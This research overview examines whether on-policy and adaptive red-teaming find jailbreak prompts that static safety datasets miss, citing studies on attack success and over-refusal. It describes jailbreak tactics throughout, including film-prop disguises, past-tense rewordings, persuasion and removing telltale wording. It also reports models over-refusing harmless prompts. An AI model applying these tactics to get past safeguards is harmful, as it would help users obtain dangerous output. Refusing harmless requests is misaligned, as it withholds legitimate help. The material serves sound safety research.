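# Whether on-policy sampling finds harmful inputs that static safety datasets miss

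## What on-policy sampling and static safety datasets are

In the safety training of language models, on-policy sampling means drawing training examples from the current version of the model being trained. A static safety dataset, the older approach, is a collection of prompts, usually with a good answer for each, that is fixed before training starts. Developers use both to teach chatbots to decline requests for help with things like fraud or harassment.

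A static safety dataset covers the requests its authors thought of. Users can phrase requests in other ways, and a model that refuses a plain request will sometimes answer a disguised version of it. On-policy sampling, in which a model is told to attack itself, is meant to find the disguises that still work on that model, including some that no dataset contains.

### How a model samples text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product of many small steps:

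P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the reinforcement learning term "policy" for this distribution over possible answers and writes it π(y | x). Text is on-policy if it was sampled from the model's current policy. Training changes the numbers inside the model and therefore its policy, so earlier text stops being on-policy as training proceeds. An answer the model gave readily at the start of training may be one it would almost never give at the end.

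Because of the random picks, the same prompt can draw a refusal on the first try and a harmful answer on the fifth. If a prompt has a 5% chance of drawing a harmful answer each time, sending it 20 times gives about a 64% chance of at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). The claim that a model refuses a prompt is therefore imprecise unless it includes the number of tries.

### Refusal training, by copying and by scoring

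Refusal training should make a chatbot decline harmful requests, such as one for a forged doctor's note, while leaving it willing to answer related harmless questions, such as what a genuine doctor's note contains. In *EOPSA* (2026), a model learns from a copy of itself that sees extra hints. The instructions require the copy to refuse harmful requests without partially complying, though it may offer constructive guidance on safe terms. It must not refuse benign requests or add safety disclaimers to its answers.

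*GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender against each other. The defender can either refuse or "safely complete", which means giving whatever help it can without the harmful part. For the forged note, that could be advice on how to ask an employer for leave.

Developers have two basic ways to train this in. Supervised fine-tuning copies fixed answers. The dataset contains the request for the note and a written refusal, and training raises the probability of each token of that refusal, given the tokens before it. In symbols, it minimises

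−[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

where the y's come from the file. As Lambert puts it, "The model never generates anything; it learns to imitate."

In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. The objective is to maximise the average score r(x, y), where the prompt x comes from a list and the answer y comes from the model π.

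*On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares copying and reinforcement learning to two ways of learning chess. Copying is like watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves but in positions a beginner rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning is like playing your own games without a coach, where you learn at the end that you lost but not which move lost the game.

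Both halves of the analogy apply to the doctor's note. Refusals in a dataset usually start at the first word, so the dataset doesn't show the model how to stop after it has written the clinic's letterhead. Reinforcement learning does cover that case, because the model writes the letterhead itself during training, but a single score for the whole reply doesn't identify the letterhead as the mistake. In on-policy distillation, the method the essay recommends, the model writes its own answer and a teacher model grades every token. "On-policy" therefore covers more than reinforcement learning with a reward at the end.

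### Attacks, judges and scores

A jailbreak is a prompt that reframes a harmful request to get it past refusal training without changing the intent. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) lists role-play, hypothetical scenarios and attempts to override the model's instructions as examples. A user who asks for a doctor's note as a film prop, but wants it realistic enough to hand to an employer, is attempting a jailbreak.

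Prompt injection exploits a different weakness, which is that an application typically feeds the model its developer's instructions, the user's message and any documents it has fetched as one stream of text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces indirect prompt injection to this merging of the data and instruction channels. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email, and the model reads them while working for somebody else, who is often the victim. In a direct attack, the attacker is the user. Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, since NIST lists jailbreaking as a technique for both direct and indirect injection. The forged note is a direct case because the person typing wants the harmful output.

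Researchers test thousands of such prompts, too many to read, so they use a judge, which is a model or classifier that labels prompts and answers. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier called WildGuard, which labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The labels are separate because a harmful prompt can draw an answer that is neither a refusal nor harmful, such as the advice about asking for leave.

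The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce an answer the judge labels harmful. If 30 of 200 disguised requests for forged documents produce such an answer, the rate is 15%. The rate depends on the set of attacks, the judge and the number of tries. Han and colleagues score answers with the published StrongREJECT grading template run on a Gemini model, so their rates are not directly comparable with those from WildGuard. NIST adds that current evaluations may understate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could achieve.

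A model can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything, so over-refusal needs to be measured too. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, often because it looks like a harmful one. Lambert gives the example of early chat models that would not explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, though he attributes such failures to data guidelines and deployment settings as well as to training. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political persuasion. Unsafe answers on three broader benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14% on average, but refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest, a test built from safe requests that sound dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%.

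*RISA* (2026), summarising earlier work on adding safety demonstrations to instruction data, reports that a small number of demonstrations improves safety, but too many make a model refuse safe prompts. Adding more harmful prompts, whatever their source, therefore may not improve the model.

### Three things called "on-policy"

A training example has a prompt and an answer, and the current model can generate either one. Writers on safety training use "on-policy" for both cases. They sometimes use "adaptive" or "online" for a related process in which the current model doesn't have to generate either. The forged note example illustrates the differences.

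**On-policy prompts.** The current model is given the plain request for a forged note and told to rewrite it so that it might get past a safety-trained model. It might produce the film-prop version, which it then answers. A judge scores the exchange, and training adjusts the weights. At the next step, the same instruction goes to the slightly changed model, which may produce a different disguise. Liu and colleagues use this arrangement, with one model as both attacker and defender. Their attacker starts from a seed request in a fixed file and is rewarded for keeping the seed's intent, so it can vary the disguise more freely than the subject.

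With **on-policy answers**, somebody writes the film-prop prompt in advance, and it stays the same throughout training. At every step, the model writes a new answer to it, and training corrects that answer. Early on, the model may produce the note; later it declines. Han and colleagues use this method.

**Target-adaptive prompts.** A person or any model tries disguises on the current version of the chatbot and keeps the ones that work. If the film-prop version gets the chatbot to write a note, that prompt goes into the next round of training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a loop for a language model called Beam. In each round, the developers trained a model, generated prompts that drew harmful answers or needless refusals from it, and added those prompts to the data for the next round. In a separate procedure, a model with the developers' safety policy in its prompt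 wrote candidate training answers, and another model rewrote the reasoning in them.

| Set-up | Who writes the prompt | Who writes the training answer | What changes as the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static dataset | Its authors, in advance | Its authors or another model, in advance | Nothing |
| On-policy prompts | The current model | Often the current model | The prompts, and usually the answers |
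| On-policy answers | The dataset's authors, in advance | The current model | The answers |
| Target-adaptive prompts | Anyone who searches for the target's failures | Anyone | The prompts, often once per round |

A prompt can fit more than one row. A model that attacks itself and keeps only the attacks that succeed produces prompts that are both on-policy and target-adaptive. A separate attacker model trained against the chatbot produces prompts that are target-adaptive but not on-policy for the chatbot, because the chatbot did not write them.

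The term "on-policy" is also ambiguous about which version of the model produced the data. Lambert notes that in reinforcement learning it means data from the exact current form of the model, while people who tune models on preferences also use it for text from an earlier checkpoint, such as the one they started from. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) classifies fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers that the model wrote earlier as off-policy. After such training, the model's token probabilities still differed substantially from those of the safety-prompted teacher it was supposed to match.

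Stored answers can still be useful if the target model wrote them. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from outside with checked answers from the target model, in an otherwise matched comparison, over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. Because the new answers were also frozen, the comparison tested the effect of whose answers a model learns from, not whether resampling them during training helps.

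Sampling on-policy answers to fixed prompts cannot produce new prompts. However training changes π(y | x), every prompt x still comes from the dataset. Resampling can reveal that the model fails on one of those prompts, and it can turn up a harmful answer nobody expected. Finding prompts the dataset lacks requires a process that writes prompts.

### Discovery and transfer

Arguments for on-policy sampling usually make two claims. The discovery claim is that it finds prompts that make the model fail and that are neither in the static dataset nor close to anything in it. The transfer claim is that training on such samples makes the model safer against attacks that differ from the training attacks in some stated way, such as a new subject or a new type of disguise. The hardest test of transfer is an adaptive attack, which someone designs or optimises against the finished model.

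Discovery is measured for a prompt, against one dataset and one model, while transfer is measured for a trained model, against a set of attacks it did not train on. Either can occur without the other.

For example, a static dataset might contain two prompts about forged banknotes, a plain request and one that presents the notes as film props. Its creators don't know that the model also complies when the request is framed as a form-filling exercise or written in a language that the safety data barely covers.

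Suppose the developers have the model attack itself, and in a thousand samples it finds the form-filling disguise. This is a discovery, because the dataset contains nothing like it. They train on it, and the model learns to refuse forms that ask for a clinic's name and a diagnosis. But the foreign-language request still works as well as before, so the training did not transfer to that attack.

Now suppose the developers never search for new prompts. They train on the original two, with fresh answers at each step, and the model happens to learn what the two have in common, which is that the user ends up with a forged note. It then also refuses the form-filling and foreign-language versions. This is transfer rather than discovery, because the developers still don't have either of those versions in their data.

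Both patterns occur in real experiments. In one comparison run, Liu and colleagues train only the attacker and keep the defender's weights fixed, so the attacks it finds cannot make that defender safer. Han and colleagues train on fixed prompts and report that their method protects better than supervised fine-tuning against an attacker optimised on the finished model.

This makes a drop in attack success rate hard to interpret by itself. A developer who replaces imitation of a static dataset with self-attack usually changes both the prompts and the answers, since the model now learns from its own. Either change could make the model safer. Isolating the effect of the prompts requires comparing two training runs in which the model learns from its own answers and only the source of the prompts differs. Showing that self-attack found harmful inputs the dataset missed also requires checking the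 prompts it found against that dataset.

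## What static safety datasets cover and where they stop

The prompts in static safety datasets come from three main sources: crowdworkers paid to attack a model, jailbreaks that ordinary users have written, and language models that rewrite existing requests. The source affects what the dataset leaves out. Crowdworkers paid per prompt, for instance, tend to repeat whichever attack is quickest to write.

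### Where the prompts come from

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to make a chatbot misbehave. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, each a short conversation. After every turn they picked the more harmful of two answers, and Anthropic used those choices to train a model that scores answers for harmlessness.

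About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more per hour by working faster. Some used a template that asked for an insulting term for X starting with the letter Y, and changed X and Y for each new attack.

The attacks also covered some types of harm more than others. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, reviewers most often tagged discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent misconduct such as lying. They tagged self-harm, child abuse, terrorism and trafficking less often. The researchers saw no attempts to get harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. In informal testing, Anthropic staff found that the chatbot would misbehave if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the released data contains no attacks of this type.

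The crowdworkers adapted their prompts to the live models they were probing, but the released prompts are static for any model that later trains on them.

Harvesting starts from attacks that people wrote for their own purposes. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched two public logs of chatbot conversations for messages that a moderation filter had flagged, then kept the about 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. The researchers read about 200 of them and named 35 tactics, and GPT-4 labelled the rest. This produced about 5,700 distinct clusters of tactics, such as hiding a request in humour or opening with a content warning.

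These prompts combined an average of about six tactics each, compared with about two for prompts from three older safety training sets, one of which contains Anthropic's crowdworker attacks. The comparison somewhat favors the harvested prompts, because the filter had already removed those that a lightly trained model refuses.

The same project used the harvested tactics to build WildJailbreak, a synthetic training set of about 262,000 prompts with answers. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests across 13 risk categories and the same number of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. GPT-4 and Mixtral then disguised both kinds with two to seven tactics at a time, producing 82,728 harmful jailbreaks and 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

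The Egida dataset, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, expands existing datasets. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets and sorted them by hand into 27 topics. They put each request through 18 published attack templates and had a model rewrite it in two more styles. This produced 61,830 prompts, or about 21 versions of each request.

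| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworker attacks | 38,961 conversations | 324 crowdworkers | The models under attack |
| WildJailbreak | About 262,000 prompts | GPT-4 and Mixtral, with tactics from real users | GPT-3.5 |
| Egida | 61,830 prompts | Nine earlier datasets, expanded with attack templates | Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small (safe answers) |

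### Clustering around common phrasings

A large dataset can hold far fewer distinct requests than its size suggests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) looked for duplicates in two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, by converting each prompt to a vector and measuring how close the vectors were. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-duplicate in the dataset. At a looser threshold, only about 11% of its prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal-sized sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, 16% at the looser threshold, but its matched sample of maths problems had only 3.5%.

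This repetition carries over when one dataset reuses another's prompts. Egida contains all 520 AdvBench prompts, even though Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues ran a tool that removes overlapping text. Golchin and Wetter, using a stricter count, found 207 distinct prompts among those 520.

Many of the prompts also share explicit wording about their purpose that few real criminals would type, such as "steal" or "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter had a model rewrite the prompts to remove such wording while keeping the aim, then tried both versions on ten models. On AdvBench, attacks succeeded 3.86% of the time on average with the original wording and 87.54% with the new wording. For HarmBench, the two averages were 10.55% and 79.10%.

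Some of that rise may have other causes. The rewriting also moved some requests into fictional settings, which is itself a jailbreak tactic, and GPT-5.1 both rewrote the prompts and judged the answers. Golchin and Wetter also work for Labelbox, which sells training data. Still, a rise this large across ten models from different developers is hard to explain unless their refusals depend heavily on wording. AdvBench and HarmBench are mainly test sets, and leading developers keep their training data private, so Golchin and Wetter say only that the private sets probably share the weakness.

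### Ageing

A static dataset can also go out of date. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. Specification staleness occurs when a developer changes its rules for how the model should respond, but the dataset still reflects the old ones. Capability staleness occurs when an older, weaker model wrote the answers, so training a newer model on them makes it worse.

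A dataset has specification staleness when its answers follow a policy the developer has since changed. For example, a dataset might answer every request for a forged doctor's note with a flat refusal. If the developer now wants the model to suggest how to ask for leave, as in the "safe completion" policy of *GPT-Red*, those answers train the model against the policy. WildJailbreak risks capability staleness because its answers come from GPT-3.5.

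The evidence for capability staleness is mixed. Irpan and colleagues compared training on old answers with consistency training, in which a model learns to answer a disguised prompt as it answers the plain one. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, training on answers from GPT-3.5 gave worse results on nearly every model. For jailbreaks, the old answers came from the previous generation of the same model family and sometimes worked better than fresh ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks more often when it trained on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash than when it trained on its own. The researchers suggest that answers from a model one generation older may not be old enough to make results worse.

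Both kinds of staleness affect answers, and a developer can fix them by generating new answers to the old prompts. Prompts go stale when developers patch known attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took strings of characters that other researchers had optimised to break an older open model and appended them to harmful requests. The strings worked for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on the newer GPT-4o. GPT-4o would have learned little from a training set full of those strings.

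### Learning the look of an attack

Even a varied, recent dataset can train a model to rely on superficial cues, which researchers call shortcut learning. If nearly every harmful prompt in the dataset contains a word like "forged" and few harmless ones do, a model can score well by refusing any prompt that contains it. The model will then help with a forgery that the user describes in milder terms, and refuse a museum curator who asks how to spot a forged signature.

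*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) cites earlier work that traced over-refusal to the attention models pay to harmful-sounding words, and measures how much individual words contribute. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) looks for the same habit in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. It alters a harmful prompt at one token, xᵢ, and records how far the log-probability of the model's refusal moves, holding the written reasoning fixed:

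sensitivity(xᵢ) = |log P(refusal | x) − log P(refusal | x with xᵢ altered)|

It repeats this with and without the standard template text around a user's message, because a model can also learn to associate refusal with the template. A high score makes a token only a candidate shortcut, since some words do make a request harmful.

*WildTeaming at Scale* shows a broader shortcut, in which a model learns to refuse prompts because they look like jailbreaks, even when they are harmless. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. When those parts included only the harmful prompts and their refusals, the model refused 54.4% of the harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. Adding the harmless prompts to the training data reduced that rate to 1.6%.

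The model trained on everything, including the added harmless prompts, also resisted other jailbreaks better. On a separate set of jailbreak templates written by users, attack success was 14.0% for this model and 36.7% for the model trained only on harmful prompts. It was also trained on twice as much WildJailbreak data, which may account for part of the difference. But the harmless lookalikes also force the model to rely on something other than style, and a model that has learned to refuse anything elaborate can miss jailbreaks that are elaborate in an unfamiliar way.

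### The past-tense failure

In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many leading models would refuse a harmful request but answer it if the user asked how people had done the same thing in the past. They took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one this way up to 20 times. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 1% of the original requests, but at least one rewording worked for 88% of the requests. The rewordings got up to 20 tries and the originals got one, but a single rewording still worked for 57%.

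The 88% figure came from using GPT-4 as the judge, while two other judges gave 65% and 73%. Results for other models ranged from 27% for Llama-3 8B to 98% for R2D2. R2D2 had been trained against the optimised strings described above, but that training did not protect it against this different attack.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible explanations. The training data may contain more harmful requests about the future or about hypothetical cases, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well, at 61% on GPT-4o, which fits either explanation.

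Adding enough of the missing examples closed this gap, even on requests that were not in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When the rewordings made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, attack success fell from 74% to zero, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. At 2%, attack success was 24% and the model refused 6% of the borderline harmless requests.

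The attack still worked after it was published, at least on small open models. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) repeated it on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, and it succeeded on 28% to 51% of requests. Those models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Park and colleagues also traced part of the failure to a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Disabling those heads lowered attack success by 4 to 10 percentage points on three models and 13 on the fourth.

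Their attempted fixes had the same trade-off as before. Supervised fine-tuning with 30% refusals reduced attack success to between 0% and 8%, but the models then refused 80% to 98.5% of a difficult set of harmless prompts. With ASGuard, which adjusts the responsible attention heads during training, attacks succeeded 8% to 19% of the time and the models refused 67% to 88% of the same harmless prompts.

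Static datasets can cover an attack of this kind, but only after someone has found it. Egida, for example, includes past-tense rewordings among its training styles.

### Safe answers that models seldom give

A model may fail on an unfamiliar attack because its training set lacked that kind of prompt, or because it can already produce a safe answer but usually doesn't. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety Alignment*, published at ICML as *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*.

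The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse 5,000 plain harmful requests, mixed with 30,000 ordinary ones, and then tested it with kinds of attacks that weren't in the training data. They first generated one answer to each attack by choosing the most likely token at each step. Then they randomly sampled up to 128 answers and kept the safest (best-of-N), so an attack succeeded only if every sampled answer was harmful.

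A second run used the same harmful requests with different training answers. GPT-4o wrote the new answers, which contain reasoning about the request, then a reflection on whether that reasoning is safe, and finally a refusal.

| Attack | Refusal training, one answer | Refusal training, safest of 64 | Reasoning training, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Users' jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
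| Pretended cipher | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the best-of-N results that the model has enough knowledge about safety but that refusal training fails to draw it out reliably. "Knowledge" is somewhat too strong a word for what these results show. A model that gives a safe answer only 5% of the time has about a 96% chance of giving at least one in 64 tries (1 − 0.95⁶⁴), and a judge that checks only for harm will pass an evasive or confused answer. The results do show that the model can produce safe answers to these attacks, and further training could make such answers more likely.

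The reasoning run is stronger evidence, because it improved safety on every unfamiliar attack without adding any new harmful prompts. But part of the improvement may come from GPT-4o, whose reasoning the smaller model learned to copy. The test sets were also small, with 100 past-tense prompts and 50 persuasive ones. The researchers checked helpfulness with coding, maths and tool-use tests, which wouldn't reveal over-refusal.

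Adding more refusal data of the same kind helped less reliably. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of harmful requests from 800 to 5,000, the 8-billion-parameter model's failure rate fell from 66% to 50% on past-tense attacks but rose on the other three unfamiliar attacks. They also increased the number of ordinary requests from 2,500 to 30,000, so the extra refusals may not have caused the rise.

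These results complicate the case for on-policy prompts. If a model fails on a new type of attack, adding examples of that attack may help, as it did with past-tense attacks. But part of the failure can come from what the model learned to do with the prompts it already had, and finding new prompts would not address that part.

### How far a fixed set of prompts can reach

The strongest argument for static prompts is that a modest number can protect against attacks outside the dataset. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues designed Egida to test this. They trained models on six broad topics, including cybercrime and hate, and tested them on three others: non-violent crime, health, and illegal weapons and substances. They also tested on attack styles that were not used in training.

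Direct preference optimisation trains a model on triples of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. On four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, it lowered attack success by 10% to 30%. For three of the four, most of the gain came from the first 2,000 examples, while the smallest Qwen model kept improving steadily as the data grew. Training cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones, at cloud prices.

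The result is good evidence that models learn more than the attacks in their training data. It also suggests that dataset builders can overrate variety, since using more attack styles or topics helped in some cases, but the amount of data mattered more.

The result may not be due to static data alone. The pool of prompts was fixed, but the researchers first ran each model on the training pool and kept only the prompts that drew an unsafe answer from it. They then used that unsafe answer as the rejected one. The prompts were therefore target-adaptive, and half of the answers were the model's own. A fully static version would give every model the same prompts and answers, and it might do worse.

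The unfamiliar attacks were fairly close to the familiar ones. All of them came from published templates, none was adaptive, and one test style belongs to the same family, ReNeLLM, as two of the training styles. The models had already been through their developers' safety training, so the 2,000 examples added to existing protection. After the researchers excluded uncertain cases, the judge, Llama Guard, agreed with human reviewers about 78% of the time, slightly more often than the reviewers agreed with each other. Judging errors could still affect the smaller differences.

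Over-refusal depended on the model. Trained on nearly 4,000 examples, the largest Llama refused more than 20% of harmless prompts on two tests. The smallest Llama, trained on 50,000 examples that included other data, refused up to 70% of the harder harmless prompts, while the largest Qwen's refusal rate barely changed.

WildJailbreak is a second case for static data. Compared with training without safety data, training on the full mix cut attack success from 71.0% to 1.7% on new prompts from the same generator, and from 66.0% to 14.0% on users' jailbreak templates from outside the dataset. As expected, the improvement was larger on the prompts most like the training data.

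A new attack can be nearly the same as an old one or nothing like it, so "seen" and "unseen" are crude labels. *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Paul Wang, 2026) proposes measuring the distance from the training data instead. The plan is to pick 47 WildJailbreak prompts that have many close neighbours, fine-tune three open models on selected examples, and test them on 2,999 prompts at varying distances in each model's own vector space. The results would show how quickly protection weakens as attacks get further from the training data, and so where new prompts would be worth finding.

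## Collecting failures in rounds against the current model

Developers can collect target-adaptive prompts in rounds, attacking the model and retraining it each time. Researchers first used crowdworkers as attackers and later used language models. Their safety studies show that a model becomes harder to attack in the same way again, but few compare the method with collecting more ordinary data. Two experiments on everyday language tasks made that comparison and reached different results.

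### The loop and its lag

One round has five steps:

1. Train a model, M₀, on the existing safety data.
2. Attack M₀. People or another model send it prompts, and a judge labels the answers.
3. Keep the prompts that drew a harmful answer, such as the film-prop request for a forged doctor's note, and drop the rest.
4. Get a safe answer to each of those prompts. A person or another model can write it, or the developer can sample M₀ until it produces one.
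5. Train on the old and new data together. This gives M₁, which becomes the target of the next round.

The data always lag one round behind the model, because they record the failures of M₀ and training on them produces M₁. Training updates the weights in many small steps. The first few updates may be enough to make the model refuse film-prop requests, and the remaining film-prop prompts then teach it little. If the same updates make the model easier to fool with a fake form, nobody finds out until the next round of attacks.

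Continuous sampling, such as Liu and colleagues' self-play, generates new attacks throughout training, so its data are at most a few steps old. Collecting attacks in rounds is slower to reflect changes in the model, but it gives people time to write attacks, check labels and rebalance the data.

### People as attackers

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, collected failures in rounds from a classifier that labels chat messages as offensive or safe. They trained the first version on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but hoped the classifier would label safe, and they saw its label after each attempt. Each round produced 1,000 successful messages, and the researchers retrained the classifier before the next round.

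In the first round, 74.3% of the workers' messages got past the classifier. That fell to 31.1% in the second round and 18.3% in the third. When the researchers then let workers write replies inside a conversation, 76.8% got past. Three rounds of single messages had not prepared the classifier for replies that are harmful only in context, such as a cheerful "yes" to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves.

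For comparison, the researchers also asked crowdworkers to write 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat. About 18% of these contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% of the adversarial messages. In a hand-labelled sample, the adversarial messages more often used negation or figurative language, or required knowledge of the world. Collecting messages against the classifier therefore produced kinds that ordinary collection mostly missed.

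The table compares the resulting classifiers by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses offensive messages or flags inoffensive ones.

| Test messages | Wikipedia data only | Plus ordinary messages | Plus adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages, all rounds | 0 (by design) | 41.8 | 67.6 |

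The classifier trained on adversarial data did much better on adversarial messages than the one trained on ordinary data, but slightly worse on other messages. Part of the loss came from false alarms, which are a classifier's equivalent of over-refusal. On Wikipedia comments, 82% of the messages flagged by the classifier trained on ordinary data were offensive, compared with 71% for the one trained on adversarial data.

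The 67.6 also makes the final classifier look better than it is, because workers wrote all of its test messages to fool earlier versions. The version trained on the first round scored 71.8 on unused messages from that round but zero on the second round's, because workers in the second round could only submit messages that it missed.

In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers hold 5,784 conversations with a range of chatbots while trying to make them say something offensive. Workers succeeded more often later in a conversation, perhaps because they had learned that chatbot's weaknesses.

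The researchers trained a classifier on these conversations and used it to screen a chatbot, which changed the subject whenever the classifier flagged a message from either side. On 180 test conversations collected the same way, the chatbot gave acceptable replies 55% of the time without screening and 94.4% with it.

Much of that improvement did not depend on the new conversations. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, also tested screening with classifiers trained on older data. With the classifier from Dinan and colleagues, 78.2% of replies were acceptable. With a newer classifier trained on the same data, 87.2% were. The older data included the adversarial messages from 2019, so it was not purely static, but the results show that a better classifier can add as much as another collection of attacks.

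### Models as attackers

Crowdworkers are slow and expensive, so later projects used a language model to write the attacks. In each round, *MART* (2023) updates both an attacker, which writes new prompts against the latest target, and the target, which trains to withstand them. According to *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the target learns only from its own answers that pass a safety check.

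After several rounds, *MART* reduced the target model's rate of unsafe answers by 84.7% according to a reward model (a model trained to score answers), but by 53.7% according to human raters. A similar gap could appear in any automated loop, because training can improve a target's scores from an automatic judge faster than it improves the target's safety.

Diao and colleagues ran three rounds on Llama-3-8B, a small open model that they had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. Each round began with 5,000 seeds, each made of three prompts from a dataset of attacks. For every seed, the attacker wrote five new prompts, and the target answered each one five times. A classifier then labeled the round's 125,000 exchanges.

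The researchers then trained both models on pairs, using direct preference optimisation. The attacker learned to prefer successful prompts over failed ones, and the target learned to prefer its safe answers over its harmful ones. The target's training used only 2,000 safety pairs per round, mixed with 7,000 to 14,000 general ones.

They also tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target. The table gives the attack success rates.

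| Attacker | Original target | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The target became much safer against each earlier attacker. The original attacker's success rate, for example, fell from 54.9% to 3.1%. But attackers trained for the same number of rounds as the target succeeded 54.9%, 59.0%, 51.5% and then 74.0% of the time, so by that measure the target was no safer at the end than at the start.

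On fixed tests, the attack success rate against the target fell from 62.2% to 7.0% for prompts from the project's own dataset, and from 20.4% to 2.5% for Anthropic's crowdworker attacks. Needless refusals on XSTest stayed about the same. The safety gains transferred to these tests, but the tests contain none of the attacks that the latest attacker had learned to write.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta built from the same base model and trained for safety, gave harmful answers to only 17.7% of the last attacker's prompts. The comparison somewhat favours Meta's model because the attacker had practised on the other target. Still, three automated rounds had not matched Meta's safety training, which the researchers say involved extensive work by human experts.

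Diao and colleagues isolated the effect of working in rounds by training the original target on the data from all three rounds in a single run. Its attack success rate on the project's own test was 26.8%, compared with 7.0% for the target trained round by round. Both used the same prompts, so new prompts cannot explain the difference. Training in rounds probably worked better because each batch of answers came from the version about to be trained, whereas most answers in the single run came from later versions of the target.

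The attacker's prompts also became less similar to the dataset it started from, with average similarity falling from 0.41 to 0.35 over the three rounds. But their similarity to Anthropic's crowdworker attacks rose from 0.38 to 0.45, so prompts that are new to one dataset can still resemble what people had already written for another.

An automated loop also needs a source of attack goals. *MTSA* (2025), which extends the method to attacks spread over several turns of conversation, took its goals from five existing datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and kept 2,073 of the 3,740. Rounds that start from these goals will not find a harm that none of the five datasets mentions.

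By late 2026, the loop had become part of the training of Beam, an open model with about 501 billion parameters. Its developer, Reflection, made it partly by merging two teacher models, one for general abilities and one for safety and alignment. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection used the safety data built up in rounds to train the second teacher, and in the final version safety examples made up 1.6% of that teacher's fine-tuning data. That figure includes direct harmful requests and harmless lookalikes as well as jailbreaks, so the attacks found in rounds were a smaller share.

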